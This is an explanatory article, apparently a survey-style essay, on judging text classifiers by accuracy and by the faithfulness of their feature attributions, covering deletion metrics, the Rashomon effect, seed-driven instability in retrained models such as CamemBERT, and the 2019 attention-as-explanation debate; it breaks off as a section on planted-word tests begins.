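# Judging text classifiers on both accuracy and the faithfulness of their feature attributions

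## Accuracy, feature attributions and faithfulness

A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of text, such as positive or negative for a film review, or one of several topics for a news story. It is a function $m$ that takes a text $x$ and returns a probability $m(x)_j$ for every possible label $j$, with the probabilities adding up to 1. The classifier predicts the label with the highest probability. Researchers mostly judge classifiers by their accuracy, the share of test texts they label correctly.

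Accuracy doesn't measure how a model arrived at its labels. A judge who relies on a classifier, or an engineer trying to fix one, may also want to know which words a prediction was based on. A feature attribution is a set of scores, one per word, that estimate how much each word contributed to the prediction. (Strictly, the scores go to tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model takes as input.) The scores come from a separate procedure, called an attribution method, which can misrepresent how the model made its prediction. An attribution is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model used.

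### Accuracy and macro-F1

Accuracy is easy to compute, but it is misleading when one class is much larger than the rest. On a set of 95 positive and 5 negative reviews, a classifier that always answers "positive" has an accuracy of 95%, even though it never finds a negative review. *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* (2020) uses the same proportions to illustrate this "accuracy paradox".

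With unequal classes, researchers often report macro-F1 instead. Of the texts to which the classifier gives label $i$, precision $P_i$ is the share that really belong to class $i$. Of the texts that really belong to class $i$, recall $R_i$ is the share that the classifier finds. The F1 score of a class is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low unless both are high, and macro-F1 is the plain average of these scores over all $n$ classes:

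$$\text{macro-F1} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{2P_iR_i}{P_i+R_i}$$

In the example, the positive class has a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is about 0.97, while the negative class has an F1 of 0. Macro-F1 is therefore about 0.49, a much fairer score for a classifier that has learned nothing. *Are Prompts All You Need?* (2025), a study of classifiers for software requirements, reports macro-F1 for this reason.

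The name macro-F1 is also used for a second formula, the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall. According to Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, the two versions can differ by as much as 0.5. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that the second version can give far too high a score to classifiers that heavily favour one class, and recommended the average of per-class scores given above. Even that average changes with the mix of classes in the test set, so a macro-F1 of 0.80 need not mean the same thing on two different datasets.

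Both measures look only at labels. If two classifiers make identical predictions, they have identical accuracy and macro-F1, whichever words they relied on.

### How attribution methods work

Dozens of attribution methods exist. The ones researchers most often apply to text fall into a few families, which define "contribution" differently.

Attention weights are the easiest attribution scores to obtain. Most current language models are transformers, networks that build a representation of each token by mixing in information from the other tokens, and attention weights are the proportions of the mix. Researchers can read them directly from the model, often from the final layer. But by that layer, the representation at the position of "acting" also carries information from "great", so a large weight there does not show that the word "acting" mattered. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong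 and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, also cites work in which quite different attention weights produced nearly the same predictions.

Gradient methods measure how much the output would change if the input changed by a tiny amount. Words can't change by tiny amounts, so the calculation uses the vector of numbers that represents each token inside the model. The gradient can be small even for an important word, because small changes barely affect the output when the model's confidence is already very high. Sarpong and Commey give a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. Moving $x$ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, but the slope at $x = 1$ is only 0.034.

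Integrated gradients repair this by averaging the slope along a straight path from a neutral starting point $x'$, the baseline, to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \partial_i f\big(z(t)\big)\,dt, \qquad z(t) = (1-t)\,x' + t\,x$$

Here $z(t)$ is the point a fraction $t$ of the way along the path, and $\partial_i f$ is the slope of the output with respect to input $i$. The scores add up exactly to $f(x) - f(x')$, and in the one-variable example the method recovers the full 0.993. However, the scores depend on the baseline, which someone has to choose. For $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1), the baseline (0, 0) gives each variable a score of ½, while the baseline (1, 0) gives scores of 0 and 1. Both results are correct, but they compare the point with different baselines. For text, a common baseline replaces each word with a neutral "mask" token.

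LIME and SHAP treat the model as a black box. LIME makes many copies of the text with random words missing, records the model's output on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. Each word's score is its coefficient in the linear model. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. A word's Shapley value is how much the output changes when that word is added to the text, averaged over all possible orders of adding the words. The exact calculation needs the model's output on every subset of words, which is 16 subsets for a four-word sentence and more than a million for twenty words. In practice, a version called KernelSHAP estimates the values from a sample of subsets, using a weighted regression much like LIME's.

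Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with a network's output score and passes it backwards layer by layer. Each unit divides the score it receives among the units that fed it, roughly in proportion to their contributions. The total stays the same at every layer, so the scores on the input add up to the output score. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) contrasts this method with gradients, using the example of an image classifier. A gradient shows which changes would make the picture more or less like a car, while relevance propagation is meant to show which parts of the existing picture count as evidence of a car.

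Attribution methods define contribution in different ways, so it is not surprising that they disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two attributions for the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. That seems right, but it does not help someone decide which of two conflicting attributions better describes the model.

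### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that earlier work had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. Choosing a classifier because its attributions make sense therefore fails, since this tests their plausibility rather than their faithfulness.

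An attribution can be plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system with an extra component, trained on human-written explanations, that writes an explanation of each decision. Its output will sound like a human reason because it was trained to imitate them, but nothing ties it to how the classifier reached its label. They also imagine a heat map, which colours words by their scores, that highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. People shown these maps would make better decisions, since a sensible-looking map does signal a correct answer. The scores would still be random, so better decisions by users are no evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but false account of what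 the prediction is based on.

An attribution can also be faithful but look wrong. Suppose a classifier has learned that reviews mentioning a certain director are nearly always positive, and it ignores most other words. An attribution that ranks the director's name first and gives "great" a score near zero is faithful, but most readers would think it broken. Samek and colleagues likewise note that a heat map of an image shows what the classifier relies on, which need not match human intuition or even fall on the object in the picture. In their experience, heat maps became more intuitive as classifiers became more accurate, but they add that a match with intuition isn't guaranteed.

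A rationale is a subset of words that a person or a model selects as the reason for a label. Several datasets include rationales marked by human annotators, and a popular test grades an attribution by how well its top words overlap with them. This overlap measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg advise keeping human judgement out of faithfulness tests altogether. They argue that anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also want correct labels kept out, because a wrong prediction needs explaining as much as a right one.

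What should a test of faithfulness use, then? Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the existing ones:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. On this view, a method that gives different attributions for two models with identical outputs is unfaithful.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Attributions for near-identical texts with the same label should then match.
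- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent of one another. This is what licenses a test that deletes the top-scored words and watches the output.

They set these out without endorsing them, and the last is false for a phrase like "not bad", where the effect of each word depends on the other. They also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no matter. An attribution simplifies a complicated function, so a critic will always find some input on which it fails. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task and type of text.

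Six years later, there is still no agreed way to make the phrase "reasoning process" precise. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) observes that most work either defines faithfulness informally or substitutes a particular test for a definition. It proposes two conditions: the scores should predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone intervenes on the input, and the model's training should have prepared it for that kind of intervention. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that the concept of faithfulness is incomplete by nature. A faithfulness score always depends on the test used, because anyone who measures faithfulness has to decide which comparisons count and how to combine them, and different decisions can be reasonable for different uses.

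### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The tests that appear most often in the literature delete words. Start with a text $x$, the label $j$ that the classifier predicts for it, and a rationale $r$. To get a rationale from an attribution, one takes the $k$ words with the highest scores. Two formulas, which come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, then compare the probability of label $j$ before and after an edit:

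$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Here $x \setminus r$ is the text without the rationale, and $m(r)_j$ is the probability given only the rationale. Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability after removing the top-scored words. Higher is better, because removing words that mattered to the prediction should lower its probability. Sufficiency is the fall in probability after keeping only those words. Lower is better, because a good rationale should be almost enough on its own to produce the prediction.

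Consider an invented classifier of film reviews and the sentence "The acting is great".

| Text given to the classifier | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| The acting is great | 0.90 |
| The acting is | 0.30 |
| great | 0.85 |
| The is great | 0.88 |
| acting | 0.50 |

One attribution method ranks "great" highest. With $k = 1$, its comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 and its sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. Another method ranks "acting" highest. Its comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02 and its sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. By both measures, "great" better explains what this classifier used.

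Either score can also be negative. A negative comprehensiveness means that the classifier became more confident after its supposedly important words were removed. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), which applies both scores to large language models, treats this as a sign that the attribution may be unfaithful.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness do not always agree. In "The acting is great and the script is wonderful", removing "great" may barely change the probability, because "wonderful" is enough to keep it high. A rationale consisting of "great" would then score very well on sufficiency and very badly on comprehensiveness. In "not bad", removing "not" drastically changes the prediction, but "not" alone gives the classifier very little evidence, so a rationale consisting of "not" would score well on comprehensiveness and badly on sufficiency. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two scores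 can rank a pair of explanations for the same prediction in opposite orders. Reporting only one score can therefore determine which method looks more faithful.

Readers should also check each paper's definitions before comparing numbers, because papers often use the same names for different formulas. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) sets sufficiency to 1 if the predicted label stays the same when only the top words remain, and to 0 if it changes. Higher is therefore better in that paper, and a change in probability that leaves the label the same does not affect the score. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) divides the fall in probability by the original probability, which would turn the 0.60 above into 0.67. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) uses the usual formulas but swaps the two descriptions in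 the accompanying text.

### Averaging over many deletions

Both scores depend on $k$, and there is rarely a good reason to prefer one value over another. The usual remedy is to delete words one after another, from the highest score to the lowest, and average the results. This is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, which Samek and colleagues introduced for images. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, write it for a text of $N$ words as

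$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r_{1:i})_j\right]$$

where $r_{1:i}$ stands for the first $i$ words in the order of deletion. A good ordering makes the probability drop early, and every later step then counts the drop again, so the average is high. This is the comprehensiveness form of AOPC. For the sufficiency form, Edin and colleagues reverse the order and delete the lowest-scored words first. If those words really are unimportant, the probability should hold up for as long as possible, and a low average is good.

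Suppose the classifier in the invented example gives 0.50 to any text that contains neither "acting" nor "great". An attribution that ranks "great" first and "acting" second produces falls of 0.60, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.40 as the four words are removed in turn, an average of 0.45. Swapping the top two words changes the falls to 0.02, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.40, an average of about 0.31. The gap is smaller than for comprehensiveness with $k = 1$ because the falls differ only at the first step.

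AOPC also has variants. The original formula includes the step before anything is deleted, where the fall is zero by definition. Including it would change the 0.45 to 0.36 with the same model and attribution. DeYoung and colleagues delete tokens in five steps, from the top 1% to the top 50%, so that long and short documents are easier to compare. AOPC's possible range also depends on the model, which makes it risky to compare the scores of different classifiers.

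### What belongs to the model and what belongs to the pair

Computing accuracy, comprehensiveness, sufficiency or AOPC requires a classifier and a set of texts. Accuracy also requires correct labels, while the other three require an attribution method but no labels. An attribution can therefore be faithful even when the prediction is wrong. If "The acting is great" came from a sarcastic review whose correct label is negative, the invented classifier's accuracy would fall, but the attribution that picked out "great" would keep its comprehensiveness of 0.60.

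Samek and colleagues' experiments show the same separation in real networks. They scored three attribution methods on existing image classifiers, which they left unchanged, so accuracy stayed the same. For 5,040 images from each of three collections, they replaced small square regions with random pixels in order of importance. Relevance propagation had the highest AOPC on all three collections. Gradient-based maps scored much lower, and on one collection they scored below a random ordering of the regions.

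Faithfulness depends on both the model and the attribution method, so changing the method changes the faithfulness but not the model's accuracy.

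## Why equally accurate classifiers can have different attributions

Two classifiers can have the same accuracy but rely on different words. Their attributions will then differ, even if both attributions are exactly right. Simple arithmetic shows that this can happen, and experiments with retrained language models suggest that it happens often.

### Two words that carry the same information

Suppose that every positive review in a collection contains both "excellent" and "superb", and no negative review contains either. Let $x_1$ be 1 if a review contains "excellent" and 0 if it doesn't, and let $x_2$ do the same for "superb". A linear classifier computes the score

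$$f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

and answers "positive" if the score is at least 0.5. Many choices of the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ work equally well:

| Weights $(w_1, w_2)$ | Both words | Only "excellent" | Only "superb" | Neither word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (2, −1) | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

Every review in the collection contains both "excellent" and "superb" or neither, so all four classifiers have an accuracy of 100%. All four also give each review the same score, but their attributions differ. In a linear classifier, a word contributes its weight times its value, and integrated gradients and the Shapley value both return exactly this contribution if the baseline is a review with neither word. For a positive review, the attributions are therefore the weights. The attribution goes entirely to "excellent" in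 one classifier and entirely to "superb" in another. In the last, "superb" counts as evidence against a positive label.

All four attributions are faithful. Removing "excellent" from a positive review changes the score of the (1, 0) classifier from 1 to 0 and leaves the score of the (0, 1) classifier at 1, as the attributions imply. The classifiers differ only on reviews that contain one of the words without the other, so they have the same accuracy on a test set with no such reviews.

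Low accuracy doesn't rule out a faithful attribution either. A classifier might label a text "positive" whenever it begins with a letter from A to M. If first letters have nothing to do with sentiment, the classifier will be about 50% accurate on a balanced test set. But an attribution that gives the first word the whole score and every other word zero describes this classifier perfectly.

In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman used the name "Rashomon effect" for the existence of many different but equally good models. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) distinguish three things that the name covers: how many near-optimal models a task allows, how often those models predict different labels for the same input, and how often they predict the same label from different features. They trained pools of 100 neural networks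 on tabular and image data, and found that the three don't always increase or decrease together. For example, varying the networks' random starting weights often led to fewer near-optimal models but more disagreement among their predictions. So even if we know that a task has many equally accurate models, we can't infer how much their attributions differ.

### The collinearity theorem

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turned the problem of redundant features into a theorem. Features are collinear when they are correlated with one another, as "excellent" and "superb" are. Let $\varphi_j(f)$ be the importance of feature $j$ in model $f$ over a whole dataset, such as its average absolute SHAP score. Caraker and colleagues consider three properties that one might want from a ranking of features:

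- It is faithful to a model $f$ if it places $j$ above $k$ whenever $\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f)$.
- It is stable if it is the same ranking for every model.
- It is complete if it decides every pair of features, with no ties.

The theorem assumes the Rashomon property, which means that for any two features in a correlated group, some model gives more importance to the first and another gives more to the second. Under this assumption, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

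The proof is short, and Caraker and colleagues also checked it in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. A complete ranking has to put either "excellent" or "superb" first. If it puts "excellent" first, a stable ranking keeps that order for every model, including the (0, 1) classifier, which gives "superb" more importance. The ranking is therefore unfaithful to that classifier. If "superb" is first, the ranking is unfaithful to the (1, 0) classifier for the same reason.

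Taken literally, a faithful ranking can't tie features that the model scores differently, so no stable ranking could be faithful to both classifiers, whether or not it was complete. Completeness matters only if faithfulness has the weaker meaning that a ranking never reverses the order of a model's scores. Caraker and colleagues seem to mean this weaker sense when they recommend ties as the solution.

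Accuracy enters through a separate argument for why the Rashomon property should hold, not through the theorem itself. Suppose swapping two features in the data changes nothing about how they relate to each other or to the label. Then for any model that gives one of them more importance, swapping their roles in the model produces another with the same expected error and the opposite ranking. If the training procedure is random and not biased toward either feature, it is equally likely to produce either ranking, so any fixed ranking of the two features will agree with only half of the models.

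Correlated features can keep the same order of importance across models if one is clearly more important than the other. Caraker and colleagues trained models on loan data with three pairs of correlated features, including a borrower's age and the length of their credit history. The order was stable in every pair because one feature clearly outweighed the other. Age, for example, contributed about three times as much as credit history. The theorem therefore matters most when features are both correlated and similarly useful. It doesn't apply when training always returns the same model.

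The theorem leaves two options. One is to compute a separate ranking for each model, which is faithful and complete but may change after retraining. The other is to average the attributions of many models and report a tie where the models disagree. Averaging the attributions (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives 0.5 for each word. This result is stable and correctly shows that the words are interchangeable, but it describes neither classifier well.

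This applies well to bag-of-words classifiers. They record which words occur in a text but not their order, so every word in the vocabulary is a feature. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 such models on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from online discussion groups. The highest-scoring word was unstable in 60% of documents. However, the models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.905, and only two pairs of words changed order more than 10% of the time. The worst pair, "eternal" and "hell", has a correlation of 0.37 and changed order about 19% of the time. Most words are only weakly correlated, so near-perfect substitutes like "excellent" and "superb" in the example are probably rare.

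The theorem applies less directly to transformers, because a token's contribution depends on the tokens around it. Caraker and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small transformer, on film-review sentences with five different random seeds, and ranked the tokens of test sentences by attention. About 14.5% of neighbouring pairs, including "not" and "bad", changed order more than 10% of the time. With only five models, a pair crosses that threshold if one model orders it differently from the other four. They call this result suggestive and say that it doesn't extend the theorem to transformers, and that doing so would need different definitions.

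The core of the argument still applies to any single text. If two models rank two of its words in opposite orders, no one ranking of those words can be faithful to both models. But this is nearly true by definition, as Caraker and colleagues acknowledge. How often equally accurate text classifiers disagree in this way is a more interesting question, and only experiments can answer it.

### Retraining the same classifier

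The usual experiment is to train the same model on the same data several times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. These choices typically include the network's starting weights, the order of the training texts, and the units that dropout temporarily switches off to prevent overfitting.

In an early test on text, Madhyastha and Jain (2019, *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*) trained convolutional and recurrent networks, the standard text classifiers before transformers, with 10 random seeds each. On IMDb film reviews, the convolutional networks had an average accuracy of 89.8% with a standard deviation of 0.79 points. Yet across their experiments, 40–60% of the most important words differed between seeds on average. The pattern was similar for attention weights, gradients and LIME. Madhyastha and Jain considered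 this a defect of the models, arguing that the reasons for a decision should be roughly the same whatever the seed. They also asked whether an interpretation belongs to one trained model or to a whole class of models.

Some of the disagreement between attributions could come from the attribution methods. LIME and KernelSHAP use random samples, so two runs on the same model can return different scores. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured this noise before comparing models. The default sample sizes in a popular library, 25 and 50, were too small for many of their models, so they used 300.

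Müller and colleagues then compared 20 recurrent networks that sort news articles by topic. The networks were trained on the same articles in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. Their average accuracy was 91%, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and their output probabilities were also almost the same, with an average distance of 0.03 between two networks' outputs on a scale from 0 to 1. The attributions were far less uniform. Müller and colleagues applied five attribution methods and measured, among other things, how many of the 11 top-scored words two networks shared. With most methods and measures, the attributions of some pairs of networks were much further apart than those of others, and the measures based on top-scored features nearly always showed large differences. They concluded that an explanation computed for one model can't be used to explain another,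 however similar their performance.

Caraker and colleagues separated the two sources of variation more directly, though on medical measurements rather than text. The order of 11% of feature pairs was unstable when they reran KernelSHAP on the same network, compared with 87% when they retrained the network 20 times. Sampling noise therefore accounted for a small part of the instability in this case.

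### Two hundred versions of CamemBERT

Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues at UCLouvain in Belgium ran the most detailed experiment on a transformer, reported in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2023). They used CamemBERT, a French language model with 110 million parameters (very small by 2026 standards), to classify press articles as news or opinion. Their dataset had 10,000 articles from the website of the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, half of each kind. They fine-tuned the model on 8,000 of these articles 200 times, each with a different random seed.

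The accuracy of the 200 models ranged from 93.1% to 96.6% on a test set of 1,000 articles. That range is too wide to treat them all as equally good, so Bogaert and colleagues looked for subsets in which even the best and worst models had no statistically significant difference in accuracy. The 100 models closest in accuracy met this condition, ranging from 95.0% to 95.7%, a difference of 7 articles. A larger test set might well reveal real differences between these models, but these results give little reason to choose one over another.

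Bogaert and colleagues then took two short news texts, of 49 and 51 tokens, that the models labelled the same way. They computed attributions with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), split the models at random into two halves, and correlated the attributions in one half with those in the other. They repeated this with 10,000 random splits. Random attributions would give a correlation of 0.

| Set of models | Accuracy | Correlation, text 1 | Correlation, text 2 |
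|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 93.1–96.6% | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| 100 closest in accuracy | 95.0–95.7% | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| 100 most accurate | 95.4–96.6% | 0.15 | 0.42 |

For the 100 closest models, the uncertainty ranges from this resampling (95% or similar) were 0.04 to 0.21 for the first text and 0.31 to 0.45 for the second. The ranges were wide but did not overlap, so agreement depended heavily on the text, though it was low on both. Agreement hardly changed with the set of models, so choosing models with nearly the same accuracy did not make their attributions more similar.

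The differences were easy to see in individual articles. In one about a parliamentary motion, two of the models gave high scores to punctuation, conjunctions and quotation marks, while a third gave high scores to nouns for political actors, such as "parties", "government" and "European Union". All three correctly labelled the article as news. A reader who saw only one of these heat maps might conclude that the classifier relies on journalistic style or on political subjects, depending on which map they saw.

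For comparison, Bogaert and colleagues trained a much simpler model, a logistic regression on 19 features of the text, such as the proportion of adjectives and the number of first-person pronouns. Its training always converges to the same solution, so its explanations were identical every time. Its accuracy was 88.9%, well below that of any of the CamemBERT models. Its explanations were perfectly stable but not perfectly faithful, because the heat maps left out two of the 19 features. Those two, average word length and a measure of vocabulary diversity, belong to the whole article and can't be assigned to particular words.

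This is strong evidence that attributions can vary a great deal between equally accurate models, but weak evidence about how much they usually vary, because the correlations come from two texts, one attribution method and one task. We also can't tell from the experiment whether the models rely on different words or LRP describes them badly. Bogaert and colleagues raise the second possibility, suggesting that a single score per token may be too simple to capture everything a transformer uses, and that this mismatch might make the scores more sensitive to the seed.

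### When the deciding word is missing

A follow-up from the same university gives some support to that suspicion. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, again fine-tuned 200 models for each task and kept sets of equally accurate ones. To measure stability, they compared each model's attribution $e_i$ for a text with the average attribution of all the other models, $\bar e_{-i}$, and averaged the correlations over the $m$ models:

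$$\mathrm{MCWME} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathrm{corr}\left(e_i,\ \bar e_{-i}\right)$$

The name stands for "mean correlation with mean explanation". The metric's values tend to be higher than correlations between individual models, because averaging cancels much of the noise. If all pairs of attributions had the same correlation $r$ and similar spread, the metric would be close to $\sqrt{r}$ for a large number of models. A value of 0.7 would then correspond to a correlation of only about 0.5 between two models, and the correlations of 0.13 and 0.38 from the CamemBERT experiment would be roughly 0.36 and 0.62 on this metric.

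Loncour and colleagues began with an artificial task. They wrote 10,000 English sentences of ten words each. Sentences in one class contained the name "John", and the other class had the same sentences with "James" instead. This planted word alone decides the label, so the correct attribution is known in advance. All 100 of the selected models reached 100% accuracy, and their LRP attributions were almost identical, with a high score for the name and very little for anything else. Shuffling the words of each sentence made the attributions slightly less stable, but they still agreed closely across models. These results show that retraining a transformer can leave its attributions nearly unchanged when a single word decides the label.

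Then they replaced "James" with a random word, so sentences in one class still contained "John" while sentences in the other had no marker. The models could still learn the task perfectly, but the stability metric fell to about 0.7 for the class with no marker.

I think this is the most instructive result of the study, because the models had little room to disagree about the task. The only reliable evidence for the second class is that "John" is absent. LRP can only give scores to words that are present, so it has to spread them over words that don't matter, and it does so differently for different models. Here the unstable attributions probably come from the format of the explanation and not from 100 different ways of solving the task. (The metric stayed well above 0 partly because words near the start, the end and the replaced position tended to get higher scores.)

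Accuracy also doesn't predict stability within a single model. The same classifiers, though perfectly accurate on both classes, had more stable attributions for one class than for the other.

Finally, Loncour and colleagues compared two real tasks. The models told abstracts of astrophysics papers from abstracts of number theory papers with 99.8% accuracy, and news from opinion in French with about 96% accuracy. Stability differed significantly between the tasks, and this difference was larger than the one caused by class or word order. Loncour and colleagues suggest that the abstracts have more distinctive vocabulary, while telling news from opinion requires a better grasp of how words relate to one another. That is plausible, but the tasks also differ in language, underlying model and average text length (148 tokens against 339), so comparing them can't establish the cause.

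### The attention debate

Researchers argued over a version of this problem in 2019, before most of these experiments. The argument was about recurrent networks whose final layer makes a prediction from an attention-weighted average of the word vectors. Many papers presented the attention weights as an explanation of the prediction.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, changed a network's attention weights while keeping the word vectors and the final layer fixed. In one negative film review, the network had put most of its attention on the word "waste". They found other weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the predicted probability of a positive label stayed at 0.01. They also searched systematically for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01. For many texts, they found weights close to the maximum possible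 distance from the originals. Even randomly shuffling the weights often made little difference to the output.

One exception was detecting diabetes from hospital discharge summaries, where a few words are strong evidence of the disease. Shuffling the weights considerably changed the prediction for patients whom the network classified as diabetic.

Jain and Wallace also compared attention with gradients and found a rank correlation of about 0.37 on IMDb reviews. The correlation rose to about 0.65 in a simpler network that processes each word separately, which suggests that the disagreement arises partly because the original network mixes information between words. They argued that attention should agree with measures like gradients better than it did, but did not claim that gradients are the correct answer.

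Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison with gradients but objected to the swapped weights. The component that computes a network's attention weights is trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had removed this component and chosen new weights separately for each text, so no trained model had produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also thought it unsurprising that alternatives exist. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, which the classifier reduces to a single number. Many different weightings can produce that number, and finding another one doesn't make the first explanation false.

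They then tested whether a complete model could learn different attention weights and still make the same predictions. They trained new networks to match the original's outputs while moving their attention as far from the original's as possible. On IMDb, the original network had an F1 score of 0.902. One new network scored 0.905, and its attention weights were at a distance of 0.615 from the original's, out of a maximum of about 0.69. The two classifiers were almost equally accurate but had very different attention, and the objection to swapping weights by hand doesn't apply because the new network learned its weights. But such networks were harder to obtain than Jain and Wallace's experiment had implied. A later study, *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022), could train them for text classification but not for question answering or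 for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also defended attention by testing whether the classifiers needed it. When they forced all attention weights to be equal, the F1 score on one news dataset only fell from 0.964 to 0.960. They argued that such datasets can't settle the debate, since attention can't be expected to explain a model that doesn't need it. This is a fair point about the debate, but it also means that readers can't assume an attention heat map from such a classifier explains its prediction.

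For the other result, they trained a simple network that sees each word without its neighbours and weights the words by a given set of attention weights. On IMDb, the F1 score was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and only 0.700 with the weights from the network trained to be different. The original weights, unlike the alternative ones, evidently pick out words that are informative on their own.

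This shows that the original attention weights contain useful information about the task. It doesn't show that they are faithful to the original network, or that the other network's weights are unfaithful to that network, since a model that works in an unusual way may need an unusual explanation. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) also argues, about both papers, that researchers can't tell whether a very different set of attention weights is a deceptive explanation or another valid one unless they know which explanations are plausible for the dataset.

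The swapping experiments showed that different attention weights can produce the same prediction, and that a heat map of those weights can suggest a more definite explanation than the model supports. They did not show that attention is always unfaithful. Wiegreffe and Pinter similarly concluded that researchers should be wary of treating attention as the only true explanation of a model, but that it may still be informative.

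### Can different attributions all be faithful?

The main objection to using any of these results as evidence about faithfulness is that the correct attributions may differ between models. The (1, 0) and (0, 1) classifiers rely on entirely different words, and both of their attributions are correct. An attribution method that gave them the same scores would be wrong about at least one of them. Caraker and colleagues agree that a ranking can change after retraining and still be faithful to the model it came from.

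I think the objection is right. How stable attributions are across models doesn't prove whether they are faithful. A method that gives every word in every text the same score is perfectly stable, as Caraker and colleagues point out, but its scores provide no information about any model.

Whether different attributions are a sign of error depends on how similar the models are, and equal accuracy is a weak kind of similarity. Two models can each get 95% of texts right but make their mistakes on different texts. They can also agree on every text in the test set and still respond differently to edited texts, like the classifiers in the "excellent" and "superb" example. There would be a strong case that their attributions should match only if they gave the same output for every possible input. Bogaert and colleagues note that some researchers dispute that attributions should match even then, because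 different procedures can produce the same answers. None of the retraining experiments establishes that the models agree on every possible input.

A more promising approach is to check whether the models' behavior differs as their attributions suggest it should. If one CamemBERT model really relies on quotation marks and another on the names of political actors, removing the quotation marks should affect the first model more than the second. If it affects both equally, at least one attribution is misleading. The studies by Bogaert and Loncour did not include such a check. In interpreting their own results, Apicella and colleagues treat low agreement between attributions as evidence that models rely on different features, but not as conclusive evidence that they work by different mechanisms.

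Instability does make it a mistake to read one model's attribution as a fact about the task. From the (1, 0) classifier, someone might conclude that "excellent" signals a positive review and "superb" doesn't. They would be right about "excellent" but wrong about "superb", even though the attribution describes the classifier perfectly. A word that scores zero may still be highly informative, because a model can be accurate without using it. Müller and colleagues see this as a serious problem for scientists who train a model on their data and use its attributions to form hypotheses about the world.

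Differences in attribution between equally accurate classifiers matter less to someone who wants to know why a particular deployed classifier made a particular decision. They need a faithful attribution for that classifier, and the attributions of other classifiers are irrelevant. Still, the choice of classifier may itself have been arbitrary. Bogaert and colleagues imagine a court that uses an automated system to reach judgments. If a hundred equally accurate versions of the system would reach the same verdict for very different reasons, giving the litigant one version's reasons is at least partly arbitrary, however well they describe that version. The reasons could also change with the next software update, even if accuracy and the verdict stayed the same.

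For claims about the task, it makes more sense to train many models and report how their attributions are distributed. A word that scores highly in nearly all of them is probably hard to replace, while one that scores highly in half of them may have a substitute. An average alone would hide the distribution, since a word that scores 0.5 in every model has the same average as a word that scores 1 in half of the models and 0 in the rest. Training more models won't reveal an error that the attribution method makes in the same way on every model.

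## Tests with planted words whose importance is known

To catch an error that an attribution method makes on every model, researchers have to know in advance which words the model used. The planted names in the John and James experiment made this possible, though that experiment was about stability. Other researchers have used planted words to check whether attributions are correct.

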